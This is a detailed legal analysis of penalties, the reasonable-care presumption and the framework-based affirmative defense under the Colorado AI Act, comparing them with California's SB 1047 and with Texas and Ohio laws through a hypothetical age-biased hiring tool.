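Colorado could penalize a violation that hurt nobody. In *State of Colorado v. Center for Excellence in Higher Education* (2023), a case against the career school chain CollegeAmerica, the Colorado Supreme Court repeated that the state need not prove injury or loss to win a civil penalty. According to guidance from the Colorado Judicial Branch, private plaintiffs must prove actual damages, but the state need not. An employer that skipped its yearly assessment could therefore have owed a penalty even if its tool treated everyone fairly. A California developer that skipped a safety test would have owed the percentage penalty only if the violation caused harm or posed an imminent threat.

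The justices also held that companies have no right to a jury when the state seeks these penalties, so a judge would have decided the case.

Colorado's attorney general could have asked for an injunction as well, and each violation of that injunction could have brought a penalty of up to $10,000. The state can also ask a court to make a company return money. That would have done little for rejected job applicants, who had paid the employer nothing, but it could have helped borrowers whom a discriminatory lending tool had overcharged. Colorado's penalties normally go to the state's general fund, while California would have put SB 1047's penalties into a fund that supports its attorney general's enforcement work.

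### How long a case could take

The CollegeAmerica case shows how slowly this route can work. The state investigated for two years before suing in 2014 over misleading claims about graduates' earnings and jobs. The trial court denied a preliminary injunction and held a four-week trial in 2017, and the judge then took about two years and nine months to rule. The 2020 judgment ordered $3 million in penalties and detailed changes to the school's conduct, but rejected the state's request that the school give up more than $232 million in tuition and fees. After two rounds of appeals and more proceedings in the trial court, the Colorado Court of Appeals upheld the judgment on December 24, 2025 (*Colorado v Center for Excellence*, 2025), by which time all of the school's campuses had closed.

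An AI case would probably have moved faster. The first trial judge was so slow that an appeals court assigned the case to someone else. Much of the later dispute was about whether the state had to prove a significant public impact, a requirement that legislators removed from the state's cases in 2019. But even an efficient investigation and trial can take years, and a company may replace an AI system several times before a court rules. Delay would have been a particular problem in California, where an injunction would often have been the state's main remedy before anyone was hurt. Without a preliminary injunction, the state might have won its order only after the model was no longer in use.

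The $3 million penalty also shows how much the old cap mattered. The state probably arrived at that figure by multiplying the $500,000 cap by its six claims under the Consumer Protection Act. According to the Colorado Court of Appeals, more than 10,000 students saw the misleading wage data before enrolling. At today's maximum of $20,000 each, the penalty for that group alone could exceed $200 million.

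### Company size and the number of people harmed

The two formulas depend on almost opposite facts. The table changes one thing at a time from the examples above. It assumes a single first violation in California and a separate violation for each applicant in Colorado.

| | Maximum under SB 1047 | Maximum under the Colorado AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $20 million: $200 million model, one person injured | $8 million: 300 employees, 400 applicants affected |
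| Ten times as many people affected | $20 million | $80 million |
| Model or company ten times as large | $200 million | $8 million |

SB 1047 would have capped the penalty for a first violation at a percentage of the model's training cost, so a developer could have estimated its maximum penalty as soon as it finished training. The cap didn't depend on how many people were hurt, which would have mattered mainly through damages. Training cost is only a rough guide to what a company can afford, though. A model that cost $200 million to train might earn a large company billions, or it might have used up most of a startup's money. In SB 53, their 2025 law on frontier AI, California legislators dropped the percentage formula and set a maximum of $1 million per violation.

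Colorado's formula suits discrimination better, because harming 4,000 people is worse than harming 400. But it doesn't adjust for company size, and the totals can become unrealistic. If 200 employers used the same flawed hiring tool and each unfairly marked down 400 applicants, the firm that built it could have faced a theoretical maximum penalty of $1.6 billion. Few software vendors could pay that, so the actual penalty would have depended mostly on the judge's view of the firm's good faith and finances.

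## Colorado's presumption that a compliant company used reasonable care

A company that followed all of the Colorado AI Act's specific rules could still be accused of not taking reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. The rebuttable presumption helped only against that claim. Breaking a specific rule, for example by never telling applicants about a hiring tool, could lead to a penalty on its own. The presumption helped less than many summaries of the act suggest, and following the NIST framework was not enough to qualify for it.

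### What a company had to show

The Colorado General Assembly's signed act set out the presumption for developers in section 6-1-1702(1) and for deployers in section 6-1-1703(1), in nearly identical language. Each provision began with the duty of reasonable care. The presumption applied only in enforcement actions by the attorney general, where a court had to presume reasonable care if the company "complied with this section" and with any additional requirements in the attorney general's rules.

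The firm that built the Denver employer's hiring tool therefore had to comply with section 6-1-1702, which mostly required it to give information to employers, the public and the attorney general. The employer had to comply with section 6-1-1703, which was much more demanding. The table lists section 6-1-1703's main duties and shows which still applied to a deployer that qualified for the small-business exemption.

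| Duty in section 6-1-1703 | Denver employer, 300 employees | Exempt deployer, fewer than 50 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Run a risk management program | Yes | No |
| Assess each system's impact every year and after major changes | Yes | No |
| Review each system every year for discrimination | Yes | No |
| Publish a statement about its systems | Yes | No |
| Notify people before a decision | Yes | Yes |
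| Explain adverse decisions and allow corrections and appeals | Yes | Yes |
| Report discovered discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes |

The impact assessment had to cover the tool's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any foreseeable risk of discrimination, and the steps the employer had taken to reduce that risk. It also had to describe how the employer measured the tool's performance and monitored it in use. The employer only had to include what it reasonably knew or could find out, so it would not have lost the presumption because a vendor withheld information. It could also reuse an assessment done to comply with another law if the two assessments were reasonably similar.

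After rejecting an applicant, the employer had to explain the main reasons, including how much the tool contributed, what type of data it processed and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and appeal, and the appeal had to allow human review if technically feasible.

The purpose of the yearly review was "to ensure" that the system was not causing discrimination. If a court had read those words as requiring a guarantee, any employer whose tool discriminated would have broken the rule and lost the presumption when it needed it. The more natural reading is that the employer had to check properly for discrimination.

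Neither section made an allowance for small mistakes. An employer that sent 9,999 notices and forgot one had not strictly complied with its section, though a judge might have overlooked the lapse. An employer that lost the presumption could still have won the case, because the attorney general would still have had to prove a lack of reasonable care.

### Where the NIST framework came in

The developer's section contained no reference to the NIST framework, so a developer could have earned the presumption without reading it. A developer that followed the framework closely could still have missed the presumption because it gave employers poor documentation.

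For deployers, the framework mattered to one duty, the risk management program. Under section 6-1-1703(2), the program had to be "reasonable considering" these factors:

- the guidance in the latest NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001, another recognized framework at least about as strict as the act, or one that the attorney general designated
- the deployer's size and complexity
- the nature and scope of its AI systems, including their intended uses
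- the sensitivity and volume of the data involved

This test is looser than compliance with a framework, which the act's separate affirmative defense did require. An employer with one hiring tool might reasonably have skipped parts of the NIST framework that a bank with hundreds of models would need. The bank might have adopted the framework in a form too thin for the amount of financial data it handled. A deployer that neglected its notices or its yearly review would not have earned the presumption, however good its program was.

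*Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act Sets the Standard for AI Governance*, a blog post from The Race to the Bottom, concludes that a company complying with a recognized framework "establishes a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care". The post cites *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act* (Rice, Lamont and Francis, 2024), a policy brief from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. But the brief ties the presumption to the duties in each section of the Act, and discusses framework compliance mainly as part of the affirmative defense. The blog post seems to have merged the presumption and the affirmative defense.

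Business groups evidently did not think the act gave them this credit, because they asked for something like it seven months after the governor signed the act. *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, would have added a presumption that systems conforming to the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework met "the related requirements" of the deployer's section. Even this presumption would probably not have excused an employer from sending notices, since it covered only the requirements to which the framework related.

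### Was the presumption circular?

The first sentence of section 6-1-1703(1) required deployers to use reasonable care, and the second presumed that a deployer had done so if it "complied with this section". The section includes the reasonable-care requirement itself, so, taken literally, the presumption applied only after a deployer had shown that it used reasonable care.

A court would very likely have rejected that reading, because it makes the presumption useless and judges try not to interpret a clause so that it has no effect. The drafting history also supports rejecting it. The official summary of the introduced bill, reprinted with a May 2024 version in the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), describes a developer's presumption as depending on compliance with "specified provisions in the bill",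 and the first provision it lists is about information for deployers. "This section" therefore most likely meant the specific duties, without the general duty of care.

The presumption was still partly circular for deployers. Their risk management program had to be "reasonable", so the attorney general could have argued that a weak program did not comply and the presumption therefore never applied. The two sides would then have argued about whether the deployer acted reasonably to decide whether to presume that it had.

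#### What it added

Even if the employer got past that argument, it is hard to say what it would gain from the presumption. Under Colorado's Rule of Evidence 301, which the Colorado Supreme Court quoted in a negligence case, *Chapman v. Harner*, a presumption in a civil case by default requires the other side to produce evidence against it but does not shift the burden of proof. The attorney general, as the party suing, already had to produce evidence of carelessness.

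The presumption might also have disappeared once the attorney general produced enough evidence against it. In *Krueger v. Ary* (2009), the Colorado Supreme Court held that presumptions of undue influence and unfairness do not continue once the other side sufficiently rebuts them. That case concerned different presumptions, and Rule 301 allows a statute to set its own rule. But the AI act set no standard for how much evidence a rebuttal needed, so a court would probably have started from the ordinary approach.

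The presumption's benefit would mostly have been practical. An employer with complete records might have won before trial if the attorney general's only evidence was a large gap in outcomes between age groups. The list of duties also gave companies some idea of what "reasonable care" meant. The attorney general's office, which had no new staff for AI cases, would probably have sued companies with missing paperwork first.

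#### What could rebut it

The attorney general could have used evidence that the employer was careless despite performing the listed duties to rebut the presumption. The employer might have ignored a warning in the developer's documentation, or used a tool meant for warehouse jobs to choose managers. Or it might have honored every applicant's right to appeal but, when applicants over 50 won most of their appeals, corrected each decision without asking why the tool kept making the same mistake.

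The attorney general could also have targeted poor testing. Rice and colleagues point out that the act did not prescribe any particular test or audit, so deployers could choose how to measure bias. Advocacy groups worried that this gave companies too much freedom to declare their own systems fair. That freedom would have made the presumption easier to earn, but the attorney general would have had a good rebuttal if an employer had chosen a test unlikely to find anything.

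The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce wanted to close off these arguments. Their draft replaced the presumption with a rule that a compliant company "shall be deemed" to have used reasonable care. They called this a clarification, but it would have prevented the attorney general from winning a reasonable-care claim against a company that had complied with the section that applied to it, whatever its managers knew.

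### A hiring tool with complete paperwork

Suppose 5,000 people apply to the Denver employer in a year, and it interviews the 500 whom the tool scores highest. It interviews 440 of the 4,000 applicants under 50 (11%) and 60 of the 1,000 who are 50 or older (6%). Assume that the two groups are equally qualified and that the gap is unlawful discrimination. The employer has a written program based on the NIST framework, a current impact assessment, a yearly review, and copies of every notice and appeal.

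The gap alone would probably not have made the employer liable, because Colorado legislators imposed a duty of care instead of prohibiting algorithmic discrimination outright, as Rice and colleagues note. The attorney general would have had to show that the risk was known or reasonably foreseeable and that the employer did not take reasonable care to prevent it. Foreseeability is easy to show for age bias in hiring, so the outcome would have depended on what was in the paperwork.

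The employer would have had a strong case if its assessment had found almost no difference in interview rates by age, and the gap had appeared only after the vendor changed the tool in October. The employer had 90 days to assess a substantial modification. If the attorney general sued over November rejections, the employer could show that it had complied with the section that applied to it and had no earlier sign of a problem.

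The employer's position would have been much weaker if the assessment had compared applicants by race and sex but ignored age. The assessment had to analyze any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination, so the attorney general could have argued that it was incomplete and that the employer did not qualify for the presumption. The employer might have replied that it did not ask applicants their age, but it could have estimated their ages from their graduation years. Even a judge who accepted the assessment as complete could still have found it careless to leave out age.

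An employer had to assess its tool to earn the presumption. It would have been in the worst position if the assessment had recorded the gap and it had kept using the tool unchanged. If it recognized the gap as discrimination and did not tell the attorney general within 90 days, it would have violated the section that applied to it and lost the presumption. If it sent the notice, it could have kept the presumption, but its own assessment would have been the best evidence against it. To keep the benefit of the presumption, it therefore also had to act on what it found.

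### Companies with fewer than 50 employees

To qualify for the small-business exemption, a deployer had to have fewer than fifty full-time employees, avoid training the system on its own data, and use the system only for purposes the developer had disclosed. If the developer supplied an impact assessment similar to the one the act required, the deployer also had to make it available to consumers. These conditions applied for as long as the company used the system, so it could have lost the exemption by hiring a fiftieth full-time employee.

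One badly worded condition was that the system "continues learning" from data other than the deployer's own. Read literally, this excluded a tool that stopped learning before it went on sale, which would have made little sense. Legislators probably meant that if the tool kept learning, the data had to come from sources other than the deployer.

An exempt deployer could earn the presumption by meeting the last three duties in the table. Benesch, a law firm, rightly says the presumption has two tiers, but it lists the yearly review among the duties of all deployers. Subsection (3) of section 6-1-1703 required that review, and the subsection did not apply to exempt deployers.

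If a property manager with 20 employees used software to screen tenants, sent the notices, and handled corrections and appeals properly, a court would have presumed that it took reasonable care to prevent discrimination, even if nobody had ever checked the software for bias. The developer might not have supplied an assessment either, because it had to provide material for one only "to the extent feasible". Without a finished assessment, the property manager had nothing to pass on and could still qualify for the presumption.

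*Colorado AI Act Two-Pager Cheat Sheet* (Rice, 2024) points out that the property manager still owed reasonable care. The attorney general could have tried to rebut the presumption by showing that the property manager never tested the software. But the property manager could have replied that legislators had deliberately excused small companies from testing, and a judge would probably have been persuaded unless the company had ignored complaints or some other specific warning.

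Legislators had a practical reason for the exemption. According to Rice and colleagues, Connecticut Senator James Maroney, whose bill was the model for Colorado's, said that a similar exemption was a response to small businesses that lacked resources and often bought ready-made products such as hiring tools. Rice and colleagues contrast this reasoning with the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used ready-made AI systems without adequate testing. Headcount is also a poor measure of risk, since a company with 20 employees can use screening software to turn away thousands of tenants. A 2024 California bill, AB 2930, would have dealt with this better by excusing deployers from impact assessments only if they had fewer than 25 employees and their tools affected fewer than 1,000 people a year.

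### The rules that the attorney general never issued

The attorney general could have settled many of these questions by rule. Section 6-1-1707(1)(e) allowed rules on "the requirements for the rebuttable presumptions", and other parts of the section covered the contents of risk management programs and impact assessments. A rule could have specified that a company did not lose the presumption by missing one notice, or that an assessment of a hiring tool had to compare results by age. The attorney general could also have made the presumption harder to get, because companies had to comply with any "additional requirements" in the rules.

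Legislators added that condition during drafting. In an early Senate version, a developer needed only to comply with its section of the bill to qualify for the presumption. The reference to additional requirements appears in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024). The Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and Colorado Chamber of Commerce later proposed limiting the attorney general to rules that did not add to the act's requirements. They argued that open-ended power to add requirements could violate Colorado's nondelegation doctrine, which limits how far legislators can hand their lawmaking power to officials.

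Nobody tested that argument, because the attorney general, Phil Weiser, never issued a rule under the 2024 act. Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, told a state senate committee that the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. He wanted developers to have the duty to assess impacts and recommended delaying the act by a year. According to StateScoop, the April 2026 joint motion to pause xAI's lawsuit stated that he did not intend to issue rules until the legislative session ended.

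By then, legislators had replaced the act. Weiser's department filed draft rules for the replacement law and a new chatbot law on August 11, 2026, according to the Colorado Attorney General's rulemaking page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) still cites section 6-1-1707 of the 2024 act as part of the department's authority. But the department had no presumption left to define because the replacement law removed it, as Rice (2026) notes in *SB 189*.

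## Colorado's defense for companies that fixed a violation and followed the NIST framework

An employer that had broken one of the Colorado AI Act's specific rules, and so could not rely on the presumption, could still have tried the act's affirmative defense. Following the NIST framework did count toward this defense, but the employer also had to find the violation on its own, fix it, and prove that it had done so. It apparently had to follow ISO/IEC 42001 as well.

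### What the company had to prove

To use the defense in section 6-1-1706(3), as published by FindLaw, a company had to prove both that it had discovered and cured the violation in one of three listed ways and that it was "otherwise in compliance" with a recognized framework for managing AI risk. That would probably have protected it from both penalties and injunctions, because subsection (2) made a violation an unfair trade practice "except as provided in subsection (3)".

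Unlike the presumption, the defense covered every kind of violation and mattered only after the attorney general had shown one. A company could use it only if it had fixed the violation.

#### Discovering the violation

Feedback counted as a way to discover the violation only if the company had encouraged "deployers or users" to provide it. Elsewhere, the act called a person affected by a decision a "consumer", so a rejected applicant might not have counted as a "user" of the tool. An employer that noticed the age gap because applicants over 50 kept winning their appeals would have been safer describing its appeals process as internal review.

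A company could also discover the violation through "adversarial testing or red teaming", as NIST defines or uses those terms. Both involve deliberately trying to make a system fail. The Denver employer might have fed its tool pairs of résumés that differed only in graduation year. Some of NIST's work in this area concerns security. For example, a draft report on the terminology of adversarial machine learning, which NIST (2026) released in November, focuses on attacks on AI agents. A judge might therefore have doubted that testing paired résumés counted as red teaming.

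That would rarely have mattered, because the third route was "an internal review process", which the act left undefined. The yearly review for discrimination would surely have qualified, as would most tests a company ran on its own system. The Colorado General Assembly also excluded self-testing from the definition of algorithmic discrimination, so the employer would not have broken the law by producing biased scores during a test.

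#### Curing it

The act did not define "cures" or set a deadline. Switching off the hiring tool would have protected future applicants but done nothing for the 400 people it had already marked down. A judge would probably have expected the employer to score them again and interview those who should have been selected.

Some violations are hard to cure. If the employer had not told applicants about the tool before rejecting them, it could no longer have given notice on time. It could have sent a late notice and reconsidered each application, but a judge might not have accepted that as a cure. Section 6-1-1707(1)(f) allowed the attorney general to write rules on the defense's requirements, which could have answered the question, but he never issued any.

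#### Proving it

Subsection (4) gave the company the burden of "demonstrating to the attorney general" that it met these conditions. This wording is strange because the attorney general would have been the company's opponent. A literal reading would have let him defeat the defense by refusing to be persuaded. A judge would more likely have decided this, since subsection (3) describes a defense in a lawsuit that has already begun. The drafters may also have wanted companies to show the attorney general their evidence early, to try to avoid a trial.

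A company could have weakened its position in other lawsuits by proving that it had discovered a violation. Companies often have lawyers commission bias tests so that attorney-client privilege keeps the results confidential. An employer that relied on such a test for its defense would probably have had to waive the privilege, and rejected applicants could then have used the results in their own discrimination suits.

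### Did a company need both standards?

The first way to satisfy the framework condition was to comply with the latest version of the NIST framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001. Section 6-1-1703(2), on risk management programs, listed the same two documents with "or". An employer could therefore have met its duty to have a program by basing it on the NIST framework alone, but still been unable to use the defense.

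If the tool had marked down 400 applicants, that employer could have owed the full $8 million because it had followed the NIST framework but not ISO/IEC 42001, even if it had found and fixed the problem on its own within days. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate but no work on the NIST framework would have had the same problem, though it could have spent less on preparing because it had no second certificate to buy.

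The employer's lawyers would have argued that "and" was a drafting mistake. Legislators had treated the standards as alternatives when they described a good risk management program, and nothing in the act explained why a company should need both for the defense. Courts sometimes read "and" as "or" when the literal meaning makes little sense.

The attorney general probably had the better argument. Legislators used "or" between the three ways of meeting this condition, so they could have listed the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 separately if they had wanted them to be alternatives. It is also not absurd to expect more of a company that has already broken the law.

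The employer could have tried the second way, which was to follow "another" nationally or internationally recognized framework that was at least about as strict as the act. It would have had trouble meeting this test with the NIST framework alone, because a company can follow that framework without offering anyone an appeal. The third way was to follow a framework that the attorney general had designated, but he designated none by rule.

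### The same violation, found by two different people

Suppose the Denver employer's analysts find in their yearly review in March that the tool has unfairly marked down 400 applicants aged 50 or over. The employer stops using the tool that week. The vendor retrains it, and the employer tests the new version, scores the 400 applicants again, and interviews those who now score high enough. In May, the employer reports the discovery to the attorney general, within the 90 days allowed. It has a current ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and records of how it applied the NIST framework.

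If the attorney general sued anyway, the defense would probably succeed. The employer would have the most trouble showing that it had cured the violation for applicants whose jobs had gone to someone else, and it might have to offer them interviews for the next openings. The report in May also mattered, because failing to send it would have been a separate violation that needed its own discovery and cure. An employer that had deliberately withheld the report would struggle to show that it discovered the failure through internal review.

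Now suppose the analysts compare applicants only by race and sex, and miss the age gap. In April a newspaper reporter sends the employer matched applications, sees that the older candidates do worse, and publishes the results. The employer then takes the same steps as in the first version, but faster. It would still probably lose the defense, because it learned about the violation from a reporter. It would also lose the defense if it learned from a letter from the attorney general's investigators.

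The employer could reply that the article contained only an allegation, and that its own check afterward discovered the violation. This argument has some support, because the act did not require the company to be the first to find the problem. But if it worked, any company could turn an accusation into a discovery by looking into it, and the list of three routes would have almost no purpose. If the analysts had found the gap two weeks before the article appeared, the defense would still have been available. Dated records of internal reviews could therefore have been very important.

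Colorado's defense resembled older regimes described in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside audits of leading AI companies. Those regimes reduce penalties for organizations that find violations through systematic auditing, disclose them promptly and correct them, but exclude certain serious or bad-faith cases. Colorado's defense had no such exclusion, so an employer that had suspected the age gap for a year before ordering a review could have tried to use it. Colorado required prompt disclosure separately, but the defense did not depend on it.

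### What it means to comply with voluntary guidance

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) describes results that an organization should aim for but sets no thresholds for meeting them. It lists fairness, with harmful biases "managed", as one characteristic of a trustworthy AI system. It would be hard to say whether a hiring tool met that standard if it led to interviews for 11% of younger applicants and 6% of older ones. An employer that had measured the gap, discussed it and written down a plan could claim to be managing it.

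Because organizations may use only parts of the framework, a judge would also have had to decide how much of it a company needed to follow to qualify for the defense. Few companies would have qualified if the judge had required evidence for every outcome in the framework, but if the judge had accepted any sincere attempt, a company could have qualified by adopting a policy with the right headings.

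Most judges would probably have asked whether the company made sensible choices for its size and risks and then carried them out. Legislators wrote a similar test for risk management programs, but not for the defense. Both sides would have hired experts to argue about what a sensible company would have done, and the company would have lost if the judge couldn't decide.

The attorney general could also have used the violation itself as evidence against the employer's claim to have followed the framework. If the tool had marked down older applicants for a year, perhaps the employer had never really followed the guidance on measuring bias. The employer could have pointed to the word "otherwise", which suggests that a judge should set aside the cured violation and look at the rest of the program. But the same poor testing could have caused the violation and weakened the whole program, so it would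 have been hard to separate the two.

### Evidence a company could have presented

The law firm Vorys had already raised this problem in a client alert on Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law, *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation*. It warned that many of the frameworks listed in the law, including NIST's, had no standard certification process, so companies might struggle to prove that they conformed. A company using Colorado's defense would have had three main kinds of evidence that it conformed.

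| Evidence | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation, backed by records | What the company did under each part of the NIST framework | The company is judging its own work |
| A published crosswalk | Which parts of ISO/IEC 42001 correspond to parts of the NIST framework | It contains nothing about the company |
| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside auditor checked how the company manages AI | It does not establish that a particular tool is fair |

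Self-attestation, a company's own declaration that it complies, would have been weak evidence alone, but the records behind it could have been the strongest evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing risk in frontier AI development, argues that AI companies must document their decisions about risk to do what the framework describes. Minutes of a meeting at which managers delayed a hiring tool because of a bad test result would have been more persuasive than a certificate, especially if they were written before the attorney general began investigating.

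A crosswalk is a table that matches the contents of one standard to those of another. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) maps ISO/IEC 42001 to the NIST framework and the European Union's AI Act. The Denver employer could have used a table like this to show that its ISO audit had already covered much of the NIST framework, but it would have needed separate evidence for whatever the audit left out. A match in the table also would not have proved that work done for one standard was enough for the other, because two standards can cover the same subject at different depths.

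Certification would have been the simplest evidence to present, but a court might have given other evidence more weight. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, notes that US courts rarely refer to ISO's cybersecurity standard when deciding what counts as reasonable security, and usually turn to NIST's. The paper predicts that courts will do the same for AI. It also warns about standards that have little to do with risk or that companies can easily game.

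Because Colorado's law joined the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 with "and", the safest approach for an employer would have been to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a crosswalk showing where the two overlap, and its own records for the rest of the NIST framework. That is a lot of preparation for a company with 300 employees and one hiring tool.

### A state law tied to the latest federal version

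The defense required compliance with the "latest version" of the NIST framework, so NIST could have changed what a Colorado company had to prove without a vote by the state legislature. Because AI changes quickly, this would have spared legislators from having to amend the act whenever NIST improved its guidance.

The act had no transition period, however. Suppose the employer followed version 1.0, cured its violation in March, and was sued in October, a month after NIST published version 2.0. The defense required that the company "is" in compliance, in the present tense. The act did not specify which version applied in this case, but a judge would probably have used the one in force when the employer cured the violation, because applying version 2.0 would punish the employer for not following a document that did not yet exist.

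A weaker NIST framework would have been a bigger problem. Any substitute framework had to be about as strict as Colorado's act, but the NIST framework itself did not. If NIST had removed its guidance on testing for bias, the revised framework would still have counted toward the defense. The attorney general could have designated additional frameworks but had no express power to remove NIST's from the list. ISO/IEC 42001 would have offered some protection if a court read the "and" between it and the NIST framework literally, because companies would then have had to follow both.

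That possibility became more likely when the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) called for removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion. The guidance on fairness and bias could have stayed, since it doesn't depend on those words. NIST could have complied by making a few small edits or by rewriting large parts of the framework.

NIST does not appear to have made the change by early December 2026, and its website describes a revised version as "in progress". *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks*, from August, also treats version 1.0 as current and notes that the framework remained in place after the January 2025 repeal of the federal executive order that had promoted it. Version 1.0 was therefore the latest version for the whole life of the Colorado AI Act, so nobody had to work out how a revision would affect the defense.

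In July 2024, NIST published a companion to the framework, the Generative AI Profile, which covers twelve areas of risk and suggests more than two hundred actions. The profile did not replace version 1.0, so a Colorado company probably did not have to follow it. Texas legislators later wrote the profile into their own law.

### Texas and Ohio

Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* in June 2025, according to *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It resembles Colorado's in places, but companies can use the Texas defense much more easily. Ohio's cybersecurity law, the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, protects companies against a different kind of lawsuit.

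| | Colorado AI Act | Texas | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits covered | The attorney general's | The attorney general's | Tort claims over data breaches |
| Must the company discover the violation? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Must it cure the violation? | Yes | Not for this defense | No |
| Framework | NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or a qualifying substitute | NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework, for internal reviews only | One of several security frameworks, in most cases |
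| How closely must it follow the framework? | "In compliance" | "Substantially complies" | "Reasonably conforms" |
| Time to adapt to a new version | None stated | None stated | One year |

#### Texas

In Texas, a company needs to follow a framework to use the defense only if it found the violation through internal review, not if it found it through testing, feedback or following a state agency's guidelines. Feedback can come from any "person who believes a violation has occurred", whether or not the company asked for it. The Denver employer lost its defense because of a reporter, but a Texas company might have kept its defense if the reporter had emailed it for comment before publishing. Read literally, the law might count even a warning letter from the attorney general as feedback, though a court would surely hesitate to let the state lose its case because of its own letter.

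Texas's defense also has no cure condition, so a company could discover a violation and use the defense without fixing it. A separate provision requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days' notice, and bars a suit if the company fixes the violation in that time, provides documents to show how, and changes its internal policies where necessary. These requirements are more specific than Colorado's single word "cures". Texas courts must also decide whether a violation was curable, because the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 if it was and $80,000 to $200,000 if it was not.

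In Texas, the hiring example would probably never reach the question of a defense. The law prohibits developing or using AI *with the intent* to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in outcomes is not enough by itself to prove intent. An employer that didn't know its tool favored younger applicants would not have violated the law. This makes the defense a little odd, since a company usually knows its own intent without red teaming. The defense would make most sense for a large company whose executives discovered that one manager had set up a tool to screen out older people.

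Texas legislators also presumed that everyone uses reasonable care, without the assessments and notices that Colorado would have required first. However, reasonable care has little bearing on a ban that depends on intent.

#### Ohio

Under Ohio's law, a business sued by customers whose data was stolen by hackers can raise an affirmative defense to tort claims that its security was inadequate. To qualify, it must have created, maintained and complied with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework, such as NIST's cybersecurity framework. It does not have to show that it discovered the breach or repaired the damage.

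Ohio's law avoids several of Colorado's problems. It bases the right scale for a program on the size of the business, the sensitivity of its data and its resources, which gives a judge some way to apply flexible guidance. It gives businesses a year to adapt when a framework changes. Where it requires a business to meet the payment card industry's standard and a second one, it uses the word "both".

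Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) compares the versions of Ohio's law that other states have adopted. Connecticut's version blocks only punitive damages and allows six months to adapt to a revised framework. Utah's does not protect a business that actually knew of a threat and failed to act. Iowa's protects a business only if it spends at least as much on its security program as its maximum probable loss, a condition few businesses are likely to find attractive.

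### Whether these defenses work

Nobody ever used Colorado's defense, and there appears to be no study of whether safe harbors like Ohio's lead companies to improve their security. There is also very little evidence from the courts, even about Ohio's safe harbor, which should offer the best evidence because it has been in force since November 2018. Counsel Stack's *Safe harbor requirements*, a page in a legal database, lists only two related cases, both from 2025.

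In *Gales v. Ohio Lottery Comm* (2025), people whose data hackers might have taken from the state lottery sued it in the Ohio Court of Claims. They argued that the state's safe harbor law, by creating a defense to claims about poor security, implied a legal duty to have good security. Judge David Cain rejected the argument because the law expressly provides no private right of action, and he dismissed the case. He did not have to decide whether the lottery's security program qualified for the defense, because the lottery had relied on other arguments, including immunity.

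The second case concerned CBIZ, a benefits company. A federal court in Ohio dismissed some of the claims against it over a cyberattack but allowed the negligence claim to continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *CBIZ Benefits Beats Some Privacy Claims in Cyberattack Lawsuit* (2025). The safe harbor covers negligence claims. Quinn Emanuel recounts that Ohio's legislative staff had expected the law to discourage some lawsuits and help courts dispose of others sooner. But a company normally needs evidence to prove an affirmative defense, and at such an early stage a court usually considers only what the plaintiffs allege.

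Two cases in eight years don't prove that the law has failed. The database may be missing some, and a strong defense could lead plaintiffs to settle for little or never sue, neither of which would show up in published decisions. But there would also be few cases if companies had ignored the law.

Studies of other security laws offer only indirect evidence. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states required companies to tell people about them, though research on these laws conflicts. *What Work?* found that New York's mandatory security rules for financial companies reduced breaches, but cautioned that the effect might not carry over to other settings. Both studies examined mandatory rules, whereas a safe harbor is optional and can change behavior only if companies think the protection is worth the effort.

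In Colorado, many companies might have decided that the defense wasn't worth the cost. Suppose the Denver employer thought it had a 1% chance each year of facing a lawsuit over its hiring tool. Even if it expected to pay the full $8 million after losing, the defense would have been worth at most $80,000 a year, and less after allowing for smaller penalties and the risk that the defense would fail. The employer would have had to pay for the ISO audit, the NIST records and the staff to maintain both. A company that wanted the certificate anyway, perhaps because its customers asked for one, would have found the defense a useful extra. Other companies had little reason to pay for it because the enforcement office was small.

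## Standards and company safety plans as evidence under SB 1047

Under SB 1047, a judge would have weighed recognized standards and the developer's own safety plan as evidence of reasonable care, but could still have ruled against a developer that did well on both. SB 1047 offered developers nothing like Colorado's presumption or defense. In 2025, California legislators considered a safe harbor in a bill on private certification of AI, but removed it before the bill became law.

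### The duty to consider guidance

Section 22603(i) of SB 1047's final text required developers to "consider industry best practices and applicable guidance". The guidance could come from NIST, the US AI Safety Institute (a body within NIST that tested advanced models), California's Government Operations Agency, or other reputable standard-setting organizations. Operators of computing clusters had almost the same duty.

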